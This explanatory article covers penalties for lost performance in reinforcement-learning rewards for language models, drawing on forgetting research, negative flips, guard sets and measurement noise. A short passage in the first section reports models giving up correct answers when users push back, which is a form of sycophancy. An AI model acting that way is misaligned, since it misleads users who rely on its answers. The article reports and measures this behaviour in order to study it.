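# Rewards that penalise lost performance during reinforcement learning, and what they cost in new learning

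## What does it mean to penalise regressions in a reward?

A regression penalty is a term in a training reward that subtracts points when a model gets worse at something it could do before. The idea answers a familiar trouble with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants: training on new material can damage old skills, so that a model drilled in mathematics reads images less reliably, or a model that has taken in one set of facts loses another. The penalty puts a price on that damage. If the price is high enough, a point lost on an old skill costs more than a point gained on a new one earns. (The word "regression" has the software engineer's sense here, a thing that used to work and no longer does. It has nothing to do with the statistical method.)

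### The training loop

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how probable each choice is. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the mapping from a prompt to probabilities over answers, and the *reward* is the number that scores what the policy produced. For many tasks, a program can supply the reward. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives as examples a checker that compares a mathematical solution with a reference solution and a test suite that generated code must pass.

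Usually, the model first generates several answers to the same prompt. The checker scores them, and the training algorithm turns the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than expected. The algorithm then makes a small change to the weights, called the *policy update*, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

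What counts as "expected" depends on the algorithm. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common choice for training models to reason, it is the average score of the group. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, give the formula:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the weight update.

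A penalty affects the weights by the same path. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that trainers commonly add a penalty to the reward based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and then compute the advantage from the modified reward. A regression penalty can replace the KL term in this formula, penalising lost performance instead of shifted probabilities.

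*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already had its main training, usually on far less data. *Low-rank adapters*, or LoRA, reduce the computing resources this takes by keeping the original weights fixed and training only some small added matrices. That makes it practical to produce many trial updates and compare them.

### Three levels of regression

A model can regress within a single conversation, without any change to its weights, if it gives up a right answer for a wrong one when the user objects. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such exchanges by whether the answer was right before and after the criticism. It reports that on biology questions, criticism turned 6.98% of the answers of Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, from right to wrong. (The introduction calls this a share of the initially correct answers, but the caption of the results table counts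 shares of all questions, which seems the better reading.) Overall accuracy fell much less, from 51.16% to 48.84%, so on that reading criticism must also have turned about 4.7% of the answers from wrong to right. Scoring only the final answers would show the small net decline but miss most of the changes in both directions.

When a model changes its answer in response to criticism, the change is a regression only if the original answer was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between dropping a right answer when the user pushes back without new information and correcting a wrong answer when relevant evidence arrives.

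It is natural to count regressions between two versions of a model question by question. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such flips between successive releases of language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, a Qwen2.5 model answered with the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its Qwen3 successor answered with the howler monkey. On a programming exercise about *n* cars driving in each direction and colliding, the older model's function correctly returned *n* × *n*, while the newer model's returned *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

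Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting at this level because knowing one fact, such as who one US president was, does not make up for forgetting another. They also note that the count can mislead in two ways. First, guessing produces right-to-wrong changes even when no knowledge has been lost. Two models that choose at random between two options will show such changes on 25% of the questions, since half of the first model's guesses are right and half of the second's are wrong. Second, a wrong answer after training may mean only that the usual prompt no longer elicits the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that reply to a plain question about a US president and then continue into program code, often with further answers embedded in it, which makes it hard for the grader to tell which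 answer to mark.

The coarsest level is the average score on an old task. Most work on *forgetting* uses this level. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) defines the term in the standard way, as the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

Whether an update is penalised can depend on whether the penalty applies to the task average or to single questions. Suppose an old task has 100 questions, of which the old model solves 60. The new model fails 6 of those 60 but solves 11 others, so its total rises to 65. A penalty on the task average would be zero, while a penalty on single questions would count six losses. Papers also define the rate of loss differently under the same name, "negative flip rate". *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all questions, which gives 6% here, while Sheng and Lu divide by the questions that the old model solved, which gives 10%.

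### What the reward can attach to

The recipe above assigns the reward to a sampled answer. This works well for regressions within a conversation, because the right answer and the worse one that replaces it are in the same exchange, where a checker can compare them. It works less well for damage caused by training. Each answer receives its reward before the update it contributes to, and that update combines the effects of every answer in the batch. If an old skill gets worse afterwards, it isn't obvious which answer to penalise.

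The alternative is to reward a proposed change to the weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL that does this, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiments is a list of the passage's implications. A LoRA update on that text produces a trial copy of the model. The trial copy then answers questions about the passage without access to it, and its accuracy determines which self-edits the training reinforces. This rewards the learning itself, and an experimenter can test a trial copy on anything, including old skills, before deciding whether to reinforce the self-edit that produced it.

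This flexibility requires a lot of computation. One round of SEAL's training used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three fine-tuning runs per self-edit. These 750 runs took about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

### Why the new task is not enough

SEAL's reward depends only on questions about the new passage, so it cannot reflect damage elsewhere. If two trial copies answer every new question identically, they earn the same reward, even if one has kept its old skills and the other has lost half of them. Training therefore equally encourages the edits that produced the two copies, however many rounds it runs.

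*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a small example of a reward that does not penalise regressions. It trained a three-layer network on two tasks together, one with handwritten digits and one with pictures of clothing, and then trained it further with a reward that checked only whether it correctly labelled a digit odd or even. Many different sets of output probabilities satisfy that check, and the network could settle on any of them. The paper measured forgetting on the clothing pictures, but performance on them did not affect the reward.

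Measurements on the new task may carry some information about old skills. In the experiments in *RL's Razor*, the KL divergence between the trained and the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted the amount of forgetting. It is disputed how far this result generalises. Sheng and Lu cite another group that found the same quantity to be of limited and inconsistent value, and Phan and colleagues object that a KL term computed on the current task does not guarantee that wider knowledge is preserved. Even if KL divergence does predict forgetting, a reward that penalises lost performance needs a measurement of the loss itself.

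To penalise regressions, a trainer needs a *guard set* of old tasks or questions on which to re-test the model, and a *reference score* for each, which is the earlier performance that new scores are compared with. The penalty protects roughly what the guard set covers. If Harmon and colleagues are right that testing one fact does not show whether the model still knows another, a guard set of chemistry questions gives little assurance that the model has kept its knowledge of history, and a trainer can hardly list everything a large model knows.

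### The price of a lost point

With a guard set in hand, the simplest regression penalty is one line of arithmetic. Let an update gain *g* points on the new task and lose *f* points on the old one, and let the *penalty weight* λ (lambda) say how much a lost point costs relative to what a gained point earns. The reward for the update is

*g* − λ*f*

and the update is worth making only if *g* exceeds λ*f*. Say that *g* is 10 and *f* is 4. At λ = 1 the reward is 10 − 4 = 6, and the update passes. At λ = 3 it is 10 − 12 = −2, and the same update fails. The break-even point lies at λ = 2.5. A weight of 1 treats the two tasks as a common purse, in which any net profit is welcome; only above 1 does a loss hurt more than an equal gain helps.

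The weight λ also determines which of several updates training favours. A second candidate update might have a gain of 5 and a loss of 1. At λ = 1, the first update scores 6 and the second scores 4, so training favours the first. At λ = 3, the scores are −2 and 2, so training favours the second. Raising λ therefore favours smaller gains on the new task when larger ones come with bigger losses elsewhere.

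*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this form for a model that selects which of its own layers to update. Here *g* is *acquisition*, the accuracy on questions about the passage just learned. *f* concerns *retention*. It is the drop in accuracy on earlier passages, each compared with the model's accuracy right after first learning that passage. The method keeps earlier passages during training only to test for forgetting, so they are a guard set. The full version of the method sets λ to 1.

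The meaning of that figure depends on *f*, which in their formula is an average over all earlier passages. After ten passages, a fall of 40 points on one and no change on the other nine gives *f* = 4, so at λ = 1 a gain of 5 points on the new passage would outweigh it. The same λ can be strict or lenient depending on how the designer combines the losses.

### Another meaning of "asymmetric"

A reward in which losses weigh more than gains is asymmetric, but papers on language models more often use the word, or the same λ, for something else. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the common scheme: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) uses it with λ = 1 to make models abstain rather than invent an answer. This reward doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Unlike a regression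 penalty, it penalises wrong answers to questions that the model has never been able to solve, and the penalty is no larger for questions that the model used to solve. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, "asymmetric" means giving more influence to prompts on which the model does badly. Xu and colleagues also call their weights asymmetric, although their scheme gives 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and −1.0 for spoiling a correct one. Results from any of these methods are at best indirect evidence about regression penalties.

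### The proposal in SEAL

Zweiger and colleagues proposed such a penalty for language models in June 2025, in the limitations section of the SEAL paper. The model's scores on earlier passages had declined with successive self-edits, and they suggested that future work could use reward shaping "to penalize regressions on earlier tasks". Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer what a system learns. They did not test the idea, and they listed it alongside other remedies, such as limiting edits to directions in the weights that leave existing knowledge undisturbed.

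The suggestion takes up part of one sentence and includes no formula or guard set. It also leaves open whether losing a point should lower the reward by more than gaining a point raises it. Judging by their titles, the three works it cites are about reward shaping in general, not forgetting.

For each passage, SEAL's training keeps whichever of five self-edits gives the best accuracy on that passage. To add the penalty, one could rank the five by *g* − λ*f* instead, but this would also require either a fixed guard set of older skills or training on sequences of passages, because SEAL's training tries each self-edit on a single passage in isolation, with no earlier passages to forget. Wang and colleagues, who built on SEAL, chose sequences. Their model works through 50 passages in a row during each training round, and each chosen update stays in place when the next passage arrives.

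## How much skill do models lose under reinforcement learning?

A regression penalty can help only if training causes regressions. Published losses under reinforcement learning range from nothing measurable to about 40 points, partly because the models and training methods differ and partly because researchers counted different things as losses.

### Counting what a model has lost

When a model learns several tasks in a row, researchers record its accuracy in a matrix. The entry R(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*. With invented figures for three tasks, it might look like this:

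| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 74 | 70 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 71 | 72 | 65 |

The diagonal (80, 70, 65) shows acquisition, and the figures below it show retention. *Backward transfer* is the average change in score on the earlier tasks from when the model learned each one to the end of training. Here task 1 lost 9 points and task 2 gained 2, so backward transfer is (−9 + 2) / 2 = −3.5. A negative value means forgetting. Some papers flip the sign and report "negative backward transfer", so a higher number is worse. The loss *f* in the reward of *Self-Consolidating Language Models* is the same kind of average.

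This calculation leaves out any skills the model had before task 1. Studies of language models often train on a single new task, so they test the model on a set of unrelated tasks before and after training and average the drops in score.

An average can hide losses on individual questions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after training it gets 10 of those wrong and 10 of the other 30 right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 10% of the questions have flipped from right to wrong, and the model has kept only 60 of its 70 original right answers, or 86%.

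To correct for the lucky guesses mentioned earlier, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. The share of flips that luck alone would produce is then

(1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor estimates the share of answers that were lucky guesses before training, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer afterwards. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, their product is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, which leaves 7% as real forgetting. The correction doesn't remove all the noise, because Harmon and colleagues drew answers with some randomness. Even without the training, a model could answer the same question differently on two occasions.

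In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so the losses and gains almost cancelled and accuracy rose by 0.05 points. A second experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a larger training set. At one learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights), average accuracy on the unrelated tasks fell by only about 3 points, but the model kept just 82% of the answers it had previously got right. The worst-hit task lost nearly 20 points. Both experiments used supervised training, so they don't show how much loss an average hides under reinforcement learning, but they do give a reason to distrust a small average drop.

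Comparing only the start and end of training can also miss losses that later training repairs. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows each fact through a long series of edits to a model's weights and counts every time a right answer has turned wrong by the next check. A fact that goes from right to wrong and back to right counts as one forgetting event, while a before-and-after test would record none. The benchmark covers direct editing of facts, again without reinforcement learning.

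### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a model to reproduce example answers, typically written by people or a stronger model. Two studies from 2025 compared how much each method makes a model forget.

Besides the digit-and-clothing experiment described in the previous section, *RL's Razor* trained two larger models. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, was trained to pick up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning used only a success-or-failure reward, with no KL penalty. Six general benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming, measured how much of its earlier ability the language model kept. The robot model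 was tested on opening and closing drawers.

Training settings affect the comparison because settings that make a model learn little also make it forget little. The study therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, drew a curve through the best combinations of new-task and old-task accuracy. With reinforcement learning, old-task accuracy stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning it fell, most sharply in mathematics, where small gains came with large losses. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not solve the problem at those sizes.

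Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give figures for more models. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the example answers. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were:

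| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A negative drop is an improvement. In five of the six GRPO runs, the average drop is close to zero, so a penalty on the average has almost nothing to act on. The exception is Llama on IFEval, with an average drop of 3.4 points across five tasks. That could come from a loss of 17 points on one task and none on the others.

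Supervised fine-tuning gained more than GRPO on IFEval, and the better method there depends on λ, the weight of the penalty for each lost point. For Qwen, supervised fine-tuning earns the higher reward if λ is below about 1.3, and GRPO does if it is above.

### Why would reinforcement learning forget less?

One proposed reason is that reinforcement learning leaves the model at a smaller KL divergence from its starting point. For a single prompt,

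KL(start ‖ trained) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

where *p*(*y*) is the starting model's probability of answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as the trained model neglects answers that the starting model favoured. In the digit-and-clothing experiment, a curve based on this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models the figure was 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse in the small experiment, at 34% to 58%.

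The other proposed reason is that reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just generated. This training can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push it towards answers it would almost never have given.

The two explanations fit together. Suppose a model gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 80% A and 20% B. *RL's Razor* proves that this rescaling is the smallest change that achieves perfect accuracy, as measured by the divergence KL(trained ‖ start). Here that divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Training the model to match example answers that were all B would give the same accuracy with a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. The paper also proves that reinforcement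 learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the nearest perfect policy, but the proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies that neural networks do not necessarily form.

### How far do the experiments separate the two reasons?

There is good evidence that training on a model's own answers, known as on-policy data, reduces forgetting. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so both studies changed one factor at a time. On the chemistry task, *RL's Razor* compared four methods that varied the source of the answers and whether the model also learned from wrong ones. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained with wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Learning from wrong answers therefore did not explain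 why GRPO caused less forgetting.

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found a similar balance of gains and drops, except in Llama models on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm, without GRPO's advantage estimate. Models trained with it learned less but usually forgot about as little. The exception was again Llama on IFEval, where the drop rose from 3.4 to 7.7 points.

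Chen and colleagues showed that the answers must also come from a recent version of the model. They generated answers from the starting model and used the correct ones for supervised training, but forgetting remained severe. It was mild or absent when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A trainer could get much of the protection this way without running full reinforcement learning.

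The evidence that KL divergence is the underlying cause is weaker. The best evidence comes from the small network, for which *RL's Razor* calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's own probabilities. Supervised training on those labels preserved more skill than reinforcement learning did. Since that training was not on-policy, this suggests that on-policy data helps because it keeps the model close to its starting point. Nobody can calculate such labels for a language model, and the measurements on language models fit this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points when it learned MMLU from its own initial answers, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 11.9 points when it learned from the larger model's answers, with a divergence of 9.2.

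That correlation may understate the link between divergence and forgetting. It pools tasks with different scales, since divergences on Countdown reached the hundreds while those on MMLU stayed below 50. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Even so, the reversals within a single task are hard to reconcile with the claim that divergence determines forgetting. *RL's Razor* does not explain why a large shift on the new task should damage old skills.

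On-policy training also protects old skills less well when the new task is far from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The version that mimicked reinforcement learning kept the old curve nearly intact when the new target was close, but began to lose it as the target moved away. If the same holds for language models, a regression penalty would matter most when the new task is very unlike what the model already does.

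### Robots that learn one task after another

Most of the experiments above involve a single round of training. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested longer sequences of training on robot models that take in camera images and instructions and output movements. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on simulated manipulation tasks one after another, using GRPO and low-rank adapters (LoRA). The model could not revisit earlier tasks, and the reward did not depend on its performance on them.

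On a set of spatial arrangement tasks, average success rose by 24.3 points to 81.2%, and forgetting was 0.3 points. In *Robots That Adapt to New Tasks*, its report on the work, the education company DeepLearning.AI describes forgetting as the average drop in success on previously learned tasks. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the lighting, the camera position, the task order, or the model and simulator. Retention also remained high over a sequence of 30 tasks.

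Removing any one part of the recipe ruined the result:

| Version | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, large model, LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Small model (12 million parameters) | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The last row is the clearest counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning by itself preserves skills, because the model trained on its own samples and still lost 40.9 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is not sufficient and that the large pretrained model and LoRA matter too. The size of the loss needs careful interpretation because the model seems to have collapsed generally. Its final success was almost 50 points below where it started, and its success on tasks outside the training sequence fell to zero. Unstable training could have caused this, as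 could one task overwriting another.

The small model's 11.4-point figure, by contrast, understates its loss. Researchers measure forgetting from the moment of learning, so it can look modest in a model that barely learned. This model's success fell by 53.7 points from the start of training, so it probably had little newly learned skill left to lose.

It is only partly clear why LoRA helps. It restricts weight changes to a small number of directions, but Hu and colleagues found only 0.6 points of forgetting even when they allowed 512 directions per layer. At that setting, LoRA's updates were on average about as varied as those of full training. Unlike LoRA, full training changed some layers far more than others, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this unevenness causes old knowledge to be overwritten.

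### Released models look less clear-cut

In the controlled experiments, models forgot less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, but Harmon and colleagues did not find the same gap when they compared almost 30 released models with the versions they came from, on 12 benchmarks. They analysed reasoning models trained by either method together, because forgetting looked similar under both. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture.

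This conflicts less with the 2025 experiments than it seems to, because released models differ in training data, size and starting point all at once, and only a few in the survey relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Those few also had different results. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, whose training included GRPO, showed substantial forgetting in many subjects, though inspection traced most of it to poor compliance with the prompt, including stray text in other languages. Intellect-2, also trained with reinforcement learning, forgot very little but barely improved at the mathematics it had trained for. The survey is still useful for designing a penalty because it counts individual flips and covers training at a realistic scale, whereas the controlled studies report averages from short runs.

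### Narrowing: a loss that one try does not reveal

The results so far are based on one answer per question. Other studies give the model many tries and report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell, meaning that the trained model was right more often on a single try but solved fewer of the problems when given 256 tries.

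An invented example with two problems shows how average single-try accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls. Before training, the model solves problem A on 30% of tries and problem B on 2%. Afterwards, it solves A on 90% and B on 0.05%. Average single-try accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 tries at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one would have only about a 12% chance of solving B. Average pass@256 therefore falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

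On-policy sampling may both protect old tasks and contribute to this loss. Training reinforces only the correct answers that the model samples. If a problem's correct solution is rare and doesn't appear in a batch, it isn't reinforced, and updates from other problems can make it even rarer.

The 2025 paper concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained model was already present in the base model. Two papers from 2026 accept much of the observation but disagree about what follows. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, argue that models narrow because standard training treats all wrong answers to a problem alike. In their GRPO runs, some wrong answers became much more probable than in the starting model, which left less probability for other approaches. They penalise such answers more heavily and report better results across the whole range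 of *k*. If they are right, narrowing comes from the usual way of computing advantages, and trainers can reduce it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. It says the standard method stalls because the hardest problems produce no correct answers to learn from, so training needs outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, to make the reward informative. By the paper's test, training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve if the model now solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same number of tries. If pass@1 rises but success over many tries stays at or below the base model's, training has only shifted probability among solutions the model already had.

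That test depends on how well the checker works. A checker that grades only the final answer also counts lucky guesses, and 256 tries give a model many chances to guess correctly. Some of the base model's apparent range may therefore be guesswork that training should remove.

The usual guard set for a regression penalty would miss narrowing. In the example, the old model fails problem B on 98% of single tries, so a trainer who fills the guard set with questions the model answers correctly on the first try would almost never include problem B. To catch the loss, the trainer would have to sample each guard question many times, both for the reference score and after an update.

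## How is a regression penalty built, and does the training algorithm preserve it?

Written out in words, the penalised reward from the first section is

reward = acquisition − λ × drop on the guard set

The designer must decide which earlier score to use as the reference, whether to reward improvements on old tasks, how to combine several old tasks into one number, and what to measure on them. The training algorithm then rescales the reward before using it, and in GRPO this rescaling can remove λ altogether.

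### Which earlier score is the reference?

The reference score can stay fixed. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting this way, comparing each trained model with the model it started from. For material that a model learns during training, the obvious fixed reference is its score right after learning it, which Wang and colleagues use in the accuracy version of their reward. The reference can also be updated during training, either to the score just before the latest update or to the best score so far.

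These rules disagree as soon as an old skill improves and then slips. Take a truncated penalty, which charges for drops and gives no credit for gains, and an old task on which the model starts at 60 points. Three updates bring the score to 70, 66 and 66. The charges, before multiplying by λ, are:

| Reference score | Update 1 (70) | Update 2 (66) | Update 3 (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start (60) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
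| Previous step | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Best so far | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The fixed reference gives no penalty for the loss because 66 is still above 60. The previous-step rule penalises the loss once and then uses 66 as the new reference, so an update that repaired the damage would receive no reward for it. The best-so-far rule keeps applying a penalty until the score is back at 70.

Using the previous step as the reference is risky if the penalty also ignores small drops. Suppose it ignores drops of up to 2 points, and a model that starts at 80 loses 1.5 points in each of ten updates. The penalty stays at zero while the model falls to 65. With the reference fixed at 80, the penalty would have started at the second update, when the total loss reached 3 points. The previous-step reference would also have captured the loss if the penalty had counted every drop, because ten penalties of 1.5 add up to the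 full 15 points.

The best-so-far rule errs in the other direction. Test scores vary by chance, so the highest score on record is usually too high. If a model's true accuracy stays at 70% and each test has 100 questions, the best of ten independent tests will on average be about 77%. The penalty then keeps lowering the reward even though the model has not got worse.

Choosing guard questions by whether the old model answered them correctly causes a similar error. Suppose the old model always solves 60 of 100 questions and solves each of the other 40 a quarter of the time. It will get about 70 right on a first test. If the designer uses those 70 as the guard set and sets the reference at 100%, the unchanged model will score only about 89% on a second test, because it will miss most of the ten questions it had solved by luck. Retesting the old model on the guard set after choosing it gives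 a fairer reference.

### Do gains on old tasks earn anything?

Unless the drop is truncated at zero, an improvement on an old task makes it negative and adds to the reward. At λ = 3 without truncation, a point gained on an old task adds three times as much reward as a point gained on the new task. The penalty then acts as a weight on old-task performance that applies equally to gains and losses.

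When the penalty is untruncated, the reference score doesn't affect how the reward ranks candidate updates. Suppose two updates both gain 10 points on the new task, but one leaves an old task at 72 and the other leaves it at 68. With a reference of 70, their rewards are 10 + 2λ and 10 − 2λ. With a reference of 90, they are 10 − 18λ and 10 − 22λ. The first update's reward is 4λ higher in both cases. Wang and colleagues use their untruncated accuracy reward only to rank candidates for the same passage, so any other set of reference scores would have led to the same choices.

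When the penalty is truncated at zero, as in λ·max(0, drop), the reference score affects the difference in penalty between two updates. Suppose one update leaves the old task at 72 and another leaves it at 68. With a reference of 70, the first incurs no penalty and the second incurs 2λ. With a reference of 60, neither is penalised.

Truncation can also stop gains on one old task from offsetting losses on another, but only if it comes before averaging. Suppose scores on three old tasks change by −10, +6 and +4 points. The average drop is zero, and truncating it leaves zero. Truncating each task's drop before averaging gives (10 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 3.3 points. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) truncates after averaging over its test questions, so in its accuracy measure a newly right answer still offsets a lost one.

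### Average or worst task?

Even when every drop is truncated, averaging understates a large loss confined to a few tasks. The 40-point loss on one passage in ten, for example, counted as only 4 points. The alternative is to penalise the largest drop on any task. The same loss would then count as 40 points, and a modest gain on new material could not outweigh it.

Under the worst-task rule, a model that loses 10 points on one task receives the same penalty as a model that loses 10 points on all ten. Once one task has declined, further losses of the same size on other tasks don't increase the penalty. The rule is also more sensitive to measurement noise than an average is.

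### Accuracy or likelihood?

Most people take keeping a skill to mean staying accurate, but measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, and the score moves in steps. With five questions per task, one changed answer moves the score by 20 percentage points. *Likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to a known answer or an old text, changes slightly with almost every update, so it can reveal damage before any answer changes. If the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 60%, that answer is still the most likely one, but by a smaller margin.

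Likelihood can also be measured without questions. Wang and colleagues use it for unlabelled text, comparing each passage's log-likelihood with its value at the previous step. Some passages have log-likelihoods that are larger in magnitude than others, so they divide each change by the earlier value before averaging. A fall from −100 to −110 then counts as 10% and a fall from −1,000 to −1,050 as 5%, although the second fall is five times as large in absolute terms.

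The drawback is that likelihood can change without any loss of knowledge. A model that has learned to write longer explanations will give a short reference answer a lower probability, even if it can still state the fact correctly. Lost knowledge can also go undetected. One measure in *STABLE* tracks the model's confidence in its own answers, so a model that became confidently wrong would pass that check.

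### How much of a measured drop is luck?

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. A drop is the difference between two such scores. If the two evaluations are independent, as when each uses a new set of questions, the difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 6.5 points. Two tests of an unchanged model will quite often differ by that much.

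If the model has lost nothing, an untruncated penalty averages zero because chance gains cancel chance losses. A truncated penalty counts only the losses, so its average is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is about 2.6 points here, or 13 points at λ = 5. At that λ, about half of all harmless updates receive no penalty, and the other half receive an average penalty of 26 points. An update that gained 10 points on new material and did no damage would still get a negative reward about 38% of the time.

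The way the designer combines old tasks changes these figures. With ten old tasks of 100 questions each and no real loss on any of them, the average false charges before multiplying by λ are:

| Rule | False charge (points) |
|---|---|
| Average, untruncated | 0 |
| Average first, then truncate | 0.8 |
| Truncate each task, then average | 2.6 |
| Worst task | 10.0 |

The two rules that best prevent gains on one task from offsetting losses on another also impose the largest penalties when no performance has been lost. With truncated drops, averaging over more old tasks does not reduce this false penalty, because each task contributes its own.

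A mistaken penalty that fell equally on all candidate updates would not change their ranking. Mistaken penalties do harm when they differ randomly between candidates, and the harm is likely to be greater if the trainer keeps only the best-scoring one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested a checker that gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, using a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. When the checker supplied the training reward, the model kept 91% of the achievable gain in one run and 106% in another, so the errors did no measurable harm. When the checker was used to pick the best of 32 answers, only 57% of the gain remained. Selection did worse because it depends on the single highest score, which is often high by luck, whereas training averages over many verdicts. The experiment had no regression penalty, but a method that commits the best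 of ten trial updates also depends on a highest score.

### Reducing false charges

Quadrupling the number of guard questions only halves the standard deviation, so going from 100 questions to 400 lowers the false penalty from 2.6 points to 1.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. If the tests are independent and accuracy is 70%, it takes about 6,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 2 points with a 5% false-alarm rate.

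Asking the same questions before and after the update helps more. Most questions are then easy for both versions of the model or hard for both, and they drop out of the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if accuracy has not changed, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(flip rate / number of questions)

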